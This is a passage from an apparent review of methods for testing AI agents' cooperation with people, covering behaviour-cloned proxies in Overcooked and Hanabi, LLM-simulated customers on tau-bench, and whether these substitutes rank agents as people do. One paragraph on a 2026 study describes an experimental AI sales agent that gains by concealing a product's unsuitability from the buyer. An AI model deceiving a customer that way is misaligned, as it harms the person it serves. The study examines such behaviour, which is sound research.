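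Wu and colleagues took 94 of the tasks from real records, such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases, so they rely less on a designer's imagination than Knott and colleagues did. But these records mostly describe what went wrong among people, and people working with an AI agent may run into different problems. No person acted as a teammate in the scored tests. Two people checked the judges' labels on 40 messages and agreed with the labels 82.5 per cent of the time. That supports the labelling, but it doesn't show whether a distressed colleague would actually return to the discussion after the agent's message.

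Automating part of the work is another way to separate causes. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) automates either the requests or the replies in a task where agents need information from one another, then measures how much performance improves. For o3 and GPT-5-mini, the main problem was failing to send information that another agent had asked for. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated more reliably but lost more performance through poor requests and submissions.

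Published tests can lose their value once developers start working towards them. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest in which several participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the scenarios available during development than on the final ones. Wu and colleagues keep 80 of their tasks private for this reason, and so far the models score about the same on those as on the public tasks.

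### Letting a program find the tests

Writing tests by hand is slow, so some researchers search for failures automatically. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with trained agents that estimate the score they will get from a given position. If one agent's estimate is 100 points and its teammate's is 20, their plans may not fit together. The method runs only the starting positions where the estimates differ by more than a set amount. It found more failures than random or evolutionary search in most of the configurations tested.

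A failure here means an unusually low score, for example one more than two standard deviations below the average. With an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 30, any game below 140 would count. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that this definition can't distinguish poor coordination from one agent playing badly. The method also needs an estimate from every player, which a person can't supply.

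Researchers in robotics have searched for failures with a simulated person instead. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes one such failure, in which the person moves to an object too quickly for the robot to infer the goal, and the robot heads for the same object. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues used a similar method in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023), and report that they could reproduce the failures from simulation in real-world interactions. This appears to be the closest that work on constructed tests has come to a check against reality. It shows that such failures can occur in real interactions, but not how often people would run into them.

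### Whether a higher score means fewer failures with people

No published study seems to have tested whether agents with higher unit-test scores cause fewer failures in games with people. It can't be taken for granted, partly because the average score ignores how often each situation arises. Here is an invented example with two agents and two tests:

| | Times per game | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
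|---|---|---|---|
| Partner needs the agent to move | 5 | 60% | 90% |
| Partner has left the keyboard | 0.05 | 95% | 50% |
| Average test score | | 77.5% | 70% |
| Expected failures per game | | 2.00 | 0.53 |

Agent A has the higher test score but fails almost four times as often. The failures also differ in severity, since a blocked path may waste two seconds while an abandoned soup can hold up the rest of the game.

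Even if we knew the frequencies exactly, we still wouldn't know whether the behaviour in a test helps the team. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026) describes language-model agents working together. Agents using one model seemed aware of their collaborators and tried to divide the work, but they had the lowest success rate because they forgot their tools and lost track of the task. Agents using another model tended to work alone and duplicate others' efforts, but had the second-highest success rate. These observations are anecdotal and involve no human partners, but they show how an agent could pass tests of considerate behaviour and still be a poor partner.

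Researchers could fairly easily compare unit test results with people's ratings in an ordinary human study. In the 73-person Overcooked study mentioned earlier, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, participants rated after every game whether the agent "frequently got in my way". Knott and colleagues' blocked-path test checks nearly the same behaviour. Researchers could run it on each agent in such a study and see whether the agents that fail get worse ratings. With only about nine players per agent, the ratings would be noisy, but a strong relationship should still be visible across the 48 agents.

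## Whether proxies trained on human play behave like people

Of the four substitutes for a person, human proxies draw most directly on what people do. Most of them begin with behaviour cloning. From recorded situations $s_i$ and the human actions $a_i$ in them, researchers train a network $\pi$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

This quantity, the prediction loss, is small when the network assigns high probabilities to the actions people took. An action it assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one it assigned 0.1 adds 2.3.

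The recordings contain only situations that people reached. When a clone plays a whole game, its own actions affect which situations come next, and a small mistake can lead to one that isn't in the recordings. The clone is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations it learned from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clone makes a mistake on 1 per cent of timesteps in familiar situations. If it always recovered, it would make four mistakes on average in a game of 400 timesteps. If the first mistake instead left it in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the game, where it made mistakes on 20 per cent of timesteps, it would average about 61. Its accuracy on recorded games would be 99 per cent in both cases.

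Even if the clone makes no mistake, an unfamiliar partner can cause the same problem by doing things that nobody did in the recordings. This is a drawback for a human proxy, since researchers want to use it with new agents.

### The first proxies in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues established the use of clones as test partners in Overcooked. For each kitchen, they collected about 16 long games between pairs of people, excluding pairs that scored less than one person could have scored alone. They split the games randomly into two halves and trained a clone on each. They used one clone as a training partner for agents and kept the other, the proxy, for testing. In three kitchens, most of the clones did about as well with copies of themselves as an average person did with another person, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

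The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after three timesteps in the same position. As far as they could tell, the rule had no unwanted effects. But if an agent doesn't give way in the ring-shaped kitchen, it can hold the proxy in place long enough to trigger the rule, and the proxy's next move is then random rather than learned from human play.

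Agents trained in self-play, or together in a small population, did far worse with the proxy than with their own training partners. An agent trained with the other clone did much better with the proxy. The test favoured this agent, because its training partner had the same design as the proxy and was built from the same set of recordings. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training clone was probably more like the proxy than like a real person.

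Their study with 60 people supported the same conclusion, but less strongly. The agent trained with a clone did best in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage over each of them was statistically significant after the researchers removed 41 games for inactivity or obstruction. With those games included, its advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

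Carroll and colleagues suspect that the differences were smaller with people because people adapt. In Cramped Room, participants could learn which route an inflexible agent took with its soup and keep out of the way. The proxy can't learn during a game, so it keeps blocking the route. The proxy identified the best agent but probably exaggerated its lead, much as the scripted tomato cook did in Yu and colleagues' kitchen. But the comparison between the proxy and human results isn't exact, because the researchers improved the agents' training settings after the human study and reran only the simulations.

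In another experiment, the researchers tested a planner that used the training clone to predict its partner's moves. When its actual partner was the proxy, the planner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, and the pair scored little or nothing. To keep the planning manageable, the researchers had made both the training clone and the proxy always choose their most likely action, so neither could break the loop, whereas a person would presumably have tried something else.

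Researchers still use these recordings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* clones its test proxies from five games in each of four kitchens and from three games, with at most six players in total, in Forced Coordination. Some researchers use a proxy alongside a human study. For example, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) tests its agent with a clone and then with people, and reports that with people it scored 22 to 47 per cent higher than a rival method.

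### From clones to sturdier proxies in Hanabi

Dizdarević and colleagues had far more data for their Hanabi challenge, AH2AC2, with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. The clones they trained also take earlier moves in the game into account. Even so, when the clones played with copies of themselves, they lost all three lives and scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of two-player games and 66 to 76 per cent of three-player games.

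Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained the clones further by reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone. The training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which rewards higher team scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used values between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four final proxies, two for each number of players. The penalty itself is

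$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}})=\sum_a \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{proxy}}(a)},$$

which is zero if both policies give every action the same probability.

Suppose that, in some position, the clone makes the conventional move 90 per cent of the time and a mistake 10 per cent. If the proxy cuts the mistake to 1 per cent, this penalty is 0.14. If it instead adopts a new convention, reversing the original probabilities, the penalty is 1.76, about twelve times as much. Training therefore strongly discourages new conventions but lets the proxy remove occasional mistakes with little penalty.

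After this stage, fewer than 1 per cent of both two-player and three-player games ended with a score of zero. The proxies averaged about 23 points with two players and 21 with three.

### How the makers checked the proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues first tested whether the proxies predicted human moves in games that neither stage of training had used. A proxy's most likely action matched the person's 63 per cent of the time with two players and 43 to 44 per cent with three. Several moves are often reasonable in Hanabi, which may explain why these figures are not higher. With two players, the person's move was among the proxy's four most likely actions 95 per cent of the time.

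The researchers then paired the proxies with the clones, since a proxy that had invented its own conventions would do badly with a partner that still followed the human ones. In three-player games, one clone scored 7.19 with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. An agent trained from the same clone without the penalty scored 3.99 with copies of itself and 6.93 with two proxies, so the penalty seems to preserve the clone's conventions.

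They also compared how much players know about the cards they play, on a scale from 0 (neither colour nor rank) to 1 (both), and how often players give a hint when a token is available. These were 0.44 and 0.47 in the two-player records, and the proxies' values were within 0.02 of them. They then went through a sample game move by move and found that the proxies followed the human conventions on 88 per cent of moves. They considered the mistakes human-like, such as following a convention that didn't apply in that position.

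These checks make it unlikely that the proxies play by conventions of their own. But they all compare the proxies with recordings of human play or with clones trained on those recordings. None had the proxies play with people, which the proxies' makers call the ultimate validation.

The checks also don't show how the proxies react to an agent with different conventions, which is what the challenge uses them to test. The researchers point out that a proxy remembers its partner's actions and can account for unexpected ones. But the people in the recordings shared a family of conventions, and in the second stage each proxy played with copies of itself, so neither stage gave the proxies examples of how people respond to a partner who doesn't know the conventions. People might repeat a hint, stop trusting their partner's hints or play more cautiously, and the proxies may do none of these.

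### Whom the Hanabi proxies represent

All the games in the training data follow the H-Group conventions, a collection of strategies that the hanab.live community publishes and teaches. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the games still vary plenty, since players combine the strategies in different ways and some know more of them than others. But a family playing Hanabi at home would probably interpret many of the same hints differently.

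Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how heavily people on the site rely on conventions. For each card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. They then subtracted the actual failure rate. In 425 games between people, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal information implied. The researchers expect these players to be near the upper end of convention use.

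The challenge therefore partly tests whether an agent knows this community's conventions. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies when given only a description of the current game, and 9.91 when also given a description of the H-Group conventions. Rewarding knowledge of the conventions is fair if the agent will play on hanab.live, but the added description might lower its score with people who have never heard of them.

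The proxies may not even represent this community fully. One H-Group technique, the finesse, uses a hint about one card to tell the partner to play a different card. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, examined 193 plays that fit this pattern. The literal information implied that 69.6 per cent of them would fail, but only 5.7 per cent did. In the same study, clones of human play kept the conventions that people share with trained agents but lost those specific to people.

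They didn't test the proxies used in the challenge, which learned from many more games. But such a loss would barely show in the behavioural statistics above. In the human games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, about 2 per cent of plays came immediately after a hint about another card. If a proxy replaced all of these with plays of cards with one more known attribute, the average knowledge per played card would rise by only about 0.01.

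### The leaderboard and its safeguards

These are some of the initial two-player results from 2025. New results appear on the challenge's website automatically, so the ranking may have changed since.

| Method | Mean score with the proxies | Loss when predicting human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
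| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 0.54 |

Off-Belief Learning uses no human data. At its first level, it trains an agent to read past actions only for their literal content, and agents at each higher level may interpret those actions a little further. The leaderboard entry is a level 4 agent. The agents in the second and fifth rows learned from the challenge's small public set of human games.

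The result for Off-Belief Learning is encouraging for methods that don't use human data, but it may depend on which parts of human play the proxies fail to reproduce. Fukushima and Puphal found that even level 5 rarely played a card in response to a hint about a different one. If the proxies seldom use the finesse, an agent that doesn't understand it loses little when playing with them, but could lose more with the people they are meant to represent. The finesse is rare even among people, though, so it may not affect the score much.

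Each result comes from 1,000 games. Hanabi scores lie between 0 and 25, so their standard deviation can't exceed 12.5, and the standard error of a mean is at most $12.5/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.4$. The first two methods therefore really do score differently with these partners. But there are only two proxies for two-player games, and playing more games with them wouldn't show how scores would vary across a larger group of people.

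According to AH2AC2's *Evaluation* page, the proxies stay hidden on a server, and a team must register its planned experiment for the organisers to review before getting access. The team then receives one key for unlimited practice with partners that make random moves, and another for a limited number of official runs. These restrictions prevent a team from making hundreds of small changes and keeping whichever version scores best with the proxies. Results are published automatically, which makes it harder to hide a bad one.

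The proxies are hidden, but they were trained on play from the site, whose games are public. Fukushima and colleagues downloaded 1,500 of these games for their own study. Dizdarević and colleagues trained a clone on their full collection of games, then trained an agent as a best response to the clone. The agent scored 22.59 with the hidden proxies, almost as much as the proxies' own 22.76. Hiding the proxies can't by itself enforce the challenge's limit on how much human data teams may use.

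Secrecy protects the test, but it also makes it harder for others to find out whether the proxies behave like people. An outside researcher can't put a proxy in an unusual position to see what it does, or let volunteers play with it, without the organisers' help.

### Accurate predictions and misleading scores

In the leaderboard, the clone trained on the public games predicts human moves better than any method except the proxies, with a loss of only 0.86, but it has the worst score, averaging 2.12 points. The best response to a clone predicts human moves very badly but averages 19.41 points. These results are for tested agents, not the proxies, but they show that predicting people and playing well with them are different skills.

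A proxy can also predict moves accurately and still produce the wrong team scores, because some moves matter far more than others. Choosing a different but equally good hint and playing the wrong card each count as one prediction error, but only the wrong card loses the team a life. Suppose that a two-player game lasts 66 turns, about the average in the records, and that each turn independently has some chance of losing a life. If the chance is 1 per cent, about 3 per cent of games end with all three lives lost. If it is 3 per cent, about 32 per cent do. A difference of two percentage points in accuracy can therefore change the number of games lost this way about tenfold.

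Dizdarević and colleagues' own experiments show accuracy and scores moving in opposite directions. They started from one two-player clone and varied the strength of the penalty:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted correctly | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Zero-score games out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 1,166 | 113 |

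Between weights of 0.2 and 0.7, the accuracy hardly changes, but the number of zero-score games rises from none to 113. A researcher who wanted a realistic partner would choose the weight at which the proxies fail as often as people do. The training data can't show how often people fail, because it has no games with a score of zero, and its lowest scores are 1 with two players and 2 with three.

Real players do worse than these records suggest. The released two-player games all scored at least 13, and Fukushima and Puphal calculate an average of 23.45 for the ones they analysed. In their other sample from the same website, the average was 18.52, and about a fifth of the games scored below 13. So the proxies learned from games without the worst failures, and reinforcement learning then removed more mistakes. Carroll and colleagues' filter had a similar effect in Overcooked, since it excluded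 the pairs of people who cooperated worst.

Some of the clone's mistakes that reinforcement learning removes are ones that people don't make. Without this training, the three-player clone scores zero in three quarters of its games, which no group of competent players does, so it would also be a poor partner. But people do forget hints and misread conventions, and a good agent has to cope with that. One agent might repeat an important hint when its partner doesn't act on it, while another might treat the delay as deliberate. The second would score higher with a proxy that never forgets, because repeating hints wastes tokens, but the first could do better with people who sometimes forget.

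Researchers could put mistakes back at the rates found in unfiltered games, but they would also need to know when people make them. Carroll and colleagues suggest a more thorough remedy, periodically retraining the human model on recordings of people playing with the current agent, but this brings back the expense that proxies are supposed to avoid.

Researchers could use existing records for a first check of how the Hanabi proxies react to unfamiliar agents. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written programs. Judged by literal information alone, people's plays were about equally risky with all three. But only 14.4 per cent of plays failed with one of the programs that choose hints with the partner's next action in mind, compared with 34.4 per cent with the program that doesn't. Researchers could pair the proxies with the same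 programs and see whether their failure rates differ as much. The comparison would be rough because the participants weren't the players the proxies learned from, and two people made more than half of the human plays. Pairing hanab.live players with the agents on the leaderboard would be a more direct test.

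## Whether language models can play the user

Dizdarević and colleagues needed more than 100,000 recorded games for their two-player Hanabi proxies. A user simulated by a language model usually needs only a written instruction, because the model can already hold a conversation. Researchers can therefore build one quickly for a new service, but it may not behave like that service's customers.

### Acting and rating

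Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, describe the conversation as a loop. At turn $t$, the simulated user writes a message $m_t$ and the tested agent answers with a reply $r_t$:

$$m_t\sim U(K,S,C_{t-1}),\qquad r_t\sim A(P,C_{t-1},m_t).$$

Here $U$ and $A$ are the language models playing the user and the agent, and $C_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. $K$ is what the user knows and wants, $S$ is the user's writing style, and $P$ is the agent's own information, such as shop policy. The two models need different information, because an agent that could read $K$ would have no reason to ask the user anything. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on when and how the simulated user reveals the information in $K$.

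In τ-bench, $K$ is the customer's hidden instruction. The automatic check of the database and the agent's messages runs when the user ends the conversation.

Language models can also rate the agent by filling in the questionnaire that a person would get afterwards. A model could act like a real customer and still rate the agent too generously, so each role needs its own comparison with people.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

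Zhou and colleagues made both comparisons. Their 451 participants and 31 simulated users worked on the same 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people covered the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how closely people resemble one another.

They summarise the results in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six components. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they handle clarification, and how they react to problems. Each combines several measures, such as the share of messages containing a polite word. If the simulator's value on a measure is $M$ and the human value is $H$, the score is

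$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

People used a polite word in 15.3 per cent of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0 per cent, which gives a score of 48. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0 per cent of their messages and GPT-4o in 1.0 per cent, which gives a score of 7. The fifth component compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated users and with real users on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares how the two groups rate the agent.

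The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another:

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 31.5 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 84.4 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to problems | 87.6 | 72.4 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rates | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
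| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 73.7 | 97.4 |
| Index | 76.0 | 71.2 | 92.7 |

About two thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people comes from communication style and ratings. On success rates, both models come close to the human figure, and GPT-4o does slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.1 even though its style is much less human. A low index therefore doesn't show that the agent's measured success rate is wrong. A high index can also be misleading, because the behavioural measures mostly compare averages. If 15 per cent of customers are always polite and the rest never are, a simulator that is polite in 15 per cent of every customer's messages gets a perfect score for politeness.

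The agent passed the automatic check in 63.6 per cent of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent. Four of the 31 simulators were models that developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound human, and the agent did worse with these than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One of them sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

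Stronger models weren't reliably better simulators either. Within the GPT series, the index rose with general ability, but in other families the two weren't reliably related. The comparison includes models up to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it doesn't show how the newest models would do.

### Customers who make it easy

One of the tasks was to return an air purifier. The simulated customer, played by GPT-4o, gave its name and ZIP code in a full sentence, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The person with the same task needed eight turns. They typed only a name and ZIP code, had to try again with a user ID, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order they meant.

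In another conversation, the agent brought up the wrong flight reservation, and the person bluntly told it so twice. On the same task, the agent told the simulated customer that a reservation didn't match the trip the customer had described. The customer apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

Zhou and colleagues' counts also show that simulators give more details early, are more uniformly polite, and push back less than people do. They argue that this creates an "easy mode" for the agent. The explanation is plausible, since an agent can't fail to ask for a detail that the customer has already supplied. But the researchers didn't test each habit separately, so we don't know how much each one affects the agent's success. Their measures of how users react to problems are also rough, because a program counts certain words in all of a user's messages, not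 just those that follow a mistake by the agent.

If the prompt is to blame, a better prompt should help. In a small trial with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, and show frustration after errors:

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | More human-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
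| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to give information, as intended, but also made it too uncertain, and the index fell by about six points. The average gap between success rates with simulated and real users also grew, from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt for one model, so it doesn't rule out prompting as a remedy. But in *Lost in Simulation*, the customer-service study with participants in four countries, a narrower instruction to limit politeness reduced the gap for the groups of people whom the simulated users had matched worst.

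### Disagreement about what succeeded

People judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations the automatic check had failed. They also judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of the conversations the check had passed. Zhou and colleagues point out that a task may have more than one reasonable solution, but the check accepts only one.

The 70.6 per cent isn't the check's error rate, however, because a participant playing a customer can't see the whole database and may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong thing or broken a policy. Other researchers have also found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. Every simulator and participant faced the same check, so the comparison between 63.6 and 77.8 per cent is still informative, but neither figure measures how many customers would be satisfied.

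Replacing the check with a language model's opinion creates a different problem, because the model's ratings can differ from people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale, and was 0.83 points more positive on a five-level question about using the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

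### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and dialects

*Lost in Simulation* used an older agent, GPT-4o, and only the retail tasks. It first kept the agent fixed and changed the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost nine points. Its success rates with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking as the customer fell between these. A developer could therefore report a five-point gain that came only from switching simulators.

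The researchers then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o in both roles and picked three tasks at each success rate, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. Compared with the results from American participants, the simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. With these participants, the agent completed 30.8 per cent of the tasks that had never succeeded in simulation, but only 39.0 per cent of those that had succeeded three times out of five.

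The underestimate, which seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that most simulators make the agent look better, partly results from how the tasks were sorted. If a group of tasks has a simulated success rate of zero, the human rate can only be equal or higher. The agent probably also failed some of these tasks by chance. An agent that completes a task 20 per cent of the time has a $0.8^5\approx33$ per cent chance of failing it five times in a row, so even a second round of simulations would probably have produced some successes. Chance is a much less convincing explanation for the drop from 60 to 39 per cent, though with three tasks per level, one unusual task can make a large difference.

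Averaged over all levels, the simulated success rate is 50 per cent by design, compared with 45.2 per cent for American participants. The overall error therefore has the same direction as in Zhou and colleagues' study, but it is smaller. (A fresh set of simulations might not average exactly 50 per cent, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

Among the Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The first figure is almost exactly the simulated average, so the whole overestimate comes from the second group. However, the averages matched for the first group because errors at different levels of difficulty cancelled out. The average gap per level, ignoring its direction, was still 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English, compared with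 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The difference in success between the two dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at almost 19 points, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among adults under 35, the gap between simulated and human results was 18.9 points for Indian participants, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

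Simulated users can also mislead a team trying to fix its agent. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and decided who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5 per cent of those with people. In 62.2 per cent of the failures with people, the user had caused the problem, for example by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A team that saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might never teach it to notice when a user is confused.

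### When the agent has its own interests

In customer service, the agent and the customer usually want much the same thing. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies situations where the person's and the AI's interests only partly overlap. In two of its scenarios, a job candidate negotiates salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI has a reason to hide something. For example, an AI sales agent earns more by concealing that a product is unsuitable.

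The researchers ran 2,000 simulated conversations and a parallel study with 290 people. They varied five features of the AI agent, including its warmth and whether it sometimes showed its reasoning to the other side. They also made the simulated users high or low in extraversion and agreeableness.

In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality had the strongest effects. With people, the agent's features mattered more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. In the sales scenario, the results almost completely reversed. A language model rated the agent less truthful in simulation when it showed its reasoning, but more truthful when it did so in conversations with people. But the participants themselves found the agent less truthful when they could see its reasoning.

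The contrast in personality effects is probably exaggerated. The simulated users were instructed to have extreme personalities, whereas 265 of the 290 participants counted as highly agreeable, leaving little variation to detect. Cohen and colleagues also estimated the strength of effects without conventional significance tests and generated all the simulated conversations with GPT-4o. Still, skewed recruitment doesn't easily explain the reversal in the sales scenario, because the researchers themselves controlled whether the agent showed its reasoning. A developer who relied on the simulation to make that decision could have chosen wrongly.

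### Simulators that favour one agent

A team can check how human-like a simulator is before using it, but the check may miss the faults that matter most. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 451-person study, tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by planting ten faults in simulated users. The tasks came from real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as apps, games and designs. In one version, the researchers told the simulated user to favour a particular agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving warmer feedback. Other versions changed the user's goal, dropped requirements or approved broken work.

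They then applied three published sets of checks, adapted from SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together. These detected six, five and six of the ten faults respectively. All three missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. A biased user can write naturally and pursue the right goal throughout, so checks that look at one conversation at a time are likely to miss the bias. Detecting it requires comparing how the user treats different agents.

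Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own checks detected all ten faults, but the result isn't independent because the same team chose the faults and designed the checks. By their main criterion, their measure also differed only slightly from SimulatorArena's on favouritism. This bias reduced agreement with a reference ranking of the agents by 0.04 on their measure and by 0.03 on SimulatorArena's, but only the 0.04 drop was statistically reliable.

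A second test separated the methods much more clearly. The researchers measured how often each score was higher for ordinary conversations than for ones with the biased user, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When every sampled conversation with the targeted agents came from the biased user, the researchers' ranking measure reached 0.99, compared with 0.64 for the best of the three older sets and 0.58 for the behavioural part of the index from the 451-person study. But the ranking measure needs a reference ranking, so it can't be used where nobody has yet compared the agents in tests with people. In this team's later comparison of simulators, the reference ranking came from about 1,000 real sessions per agent.

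Simulated users can fail to distinguish between agents even when no fault has been planted. One real user had asked for a YouTube channel package, including a logo and banner. In simulated versions of the session, one agent produced both images and another supplied only prompts for creating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

### The evidence in favour of simulated users

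Dou and colleagues report more encouraging results. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on maths problems or documents and then rated them. From each conversation, they extracted a user profile covering traits such as message length, how often the person asked for clarification, and how they gave feedback. GPT-4o then played the user with and without this profile.

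In the tutoring task, the simulated user's messages averaged about 90 words without a profile and 23.5 with the best profile, compared with 15.5 for people. Spearman's correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, less than 3 per cent of the cost of a human one.

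These correlations don't show that the simulator ranked the nine assistants nearly correctly. Dou and colleagues calculated them over 27 groups, each pairing one assistant with one difficulty level or document type. If people and the simulator both gave lower ratings on harder problems, the correlation would rise even if they disagreed about which assistant was best.

The profiles may also have helped in an unintended way. If a poor assistant annoyed someone, the profile could describe that person as critical, and the simulated user would then criticise the same assistant again. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues included this kind of leak among the ten faults they listed. However, they also tested six simulators against a ranking of nine agents based on separate real sessions, and SimulatorArena's did best. Its Kendall correlation with the reference ranking was 0.67, so about 30 of the 36 pairs of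 agents were in the same order. The same language model had labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so part of the agreement could come from how that model labels reactions.

Training may help with one of the main weaknesses of simulators, which is that they react too mildly to mistakes. *ConvApparel* reports that a shopping simulator trained only on conversations with a well-performing assistant still reacted much as real users do when the assistant performed badly.

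Defenders can also argue that a simulator that produces the wrong level of success may be good enough for broad comparisons, since an equal error for every agent leaves their order unchanged. Language models that rate too generously can also rank agents sensibly. When GPT-4o rated people's conversations in SimulatorArena, its ratings correlated with those people's own ratings at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in document writing, again over 27 groups. Zhou and colleagues themselves recommend simulators for comparing many agents, provided that people repeat a smaller set of the tasks.

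The argument depends on the error being about the same for every agent. Their study couldn't test this because all 451 participants used the same agent, and the behaviour they found gives a reason to expect the error to differ between agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent is good at asking customers for missing details and succeeds with 70 per cent of people, while another tends to guess and succeeds with 60 per cent. With a simulated customer who supplies every detail in the first message, both might reach 78 per cent. The simulator would then overstate the first agent's success rate by 8 points and the second's by 18, hiding the first agent's advantage.

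## Whether the tests rank agents as people do

Researchers have to test the same agents with people and with the substitute to find out whether both rank them the same way. Wang and colleagues did so in two Overcooked kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each of their 145 participants played one game per kitchen with seven agents, each trained by a different method. The published comparison covers five of these methods.

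Two of the five are ordinary self-play and hidden-utility self-play, which trains an agent with biased partners. Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an agent with a pool of self-play agents and weaker versions of them saved earlier in training. The "varied pool" method is similar but gives the partners in its pool a bonus for varied behaviour. The "growing pool" method keeps adding agents, each meant to work well with partners that the existing agents cooperate with badly.

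Wang and colleagues ranked the five methods by their results with people and with three kinds of substitute. Rank 1 is the best:

| Method | Ring: people | Ring: biased partners | Ring: human proxy | Ring: self-play agents | Circuit: people | Circuit: biased partners | Circuit: human proxy | Circuit: self-play agents |
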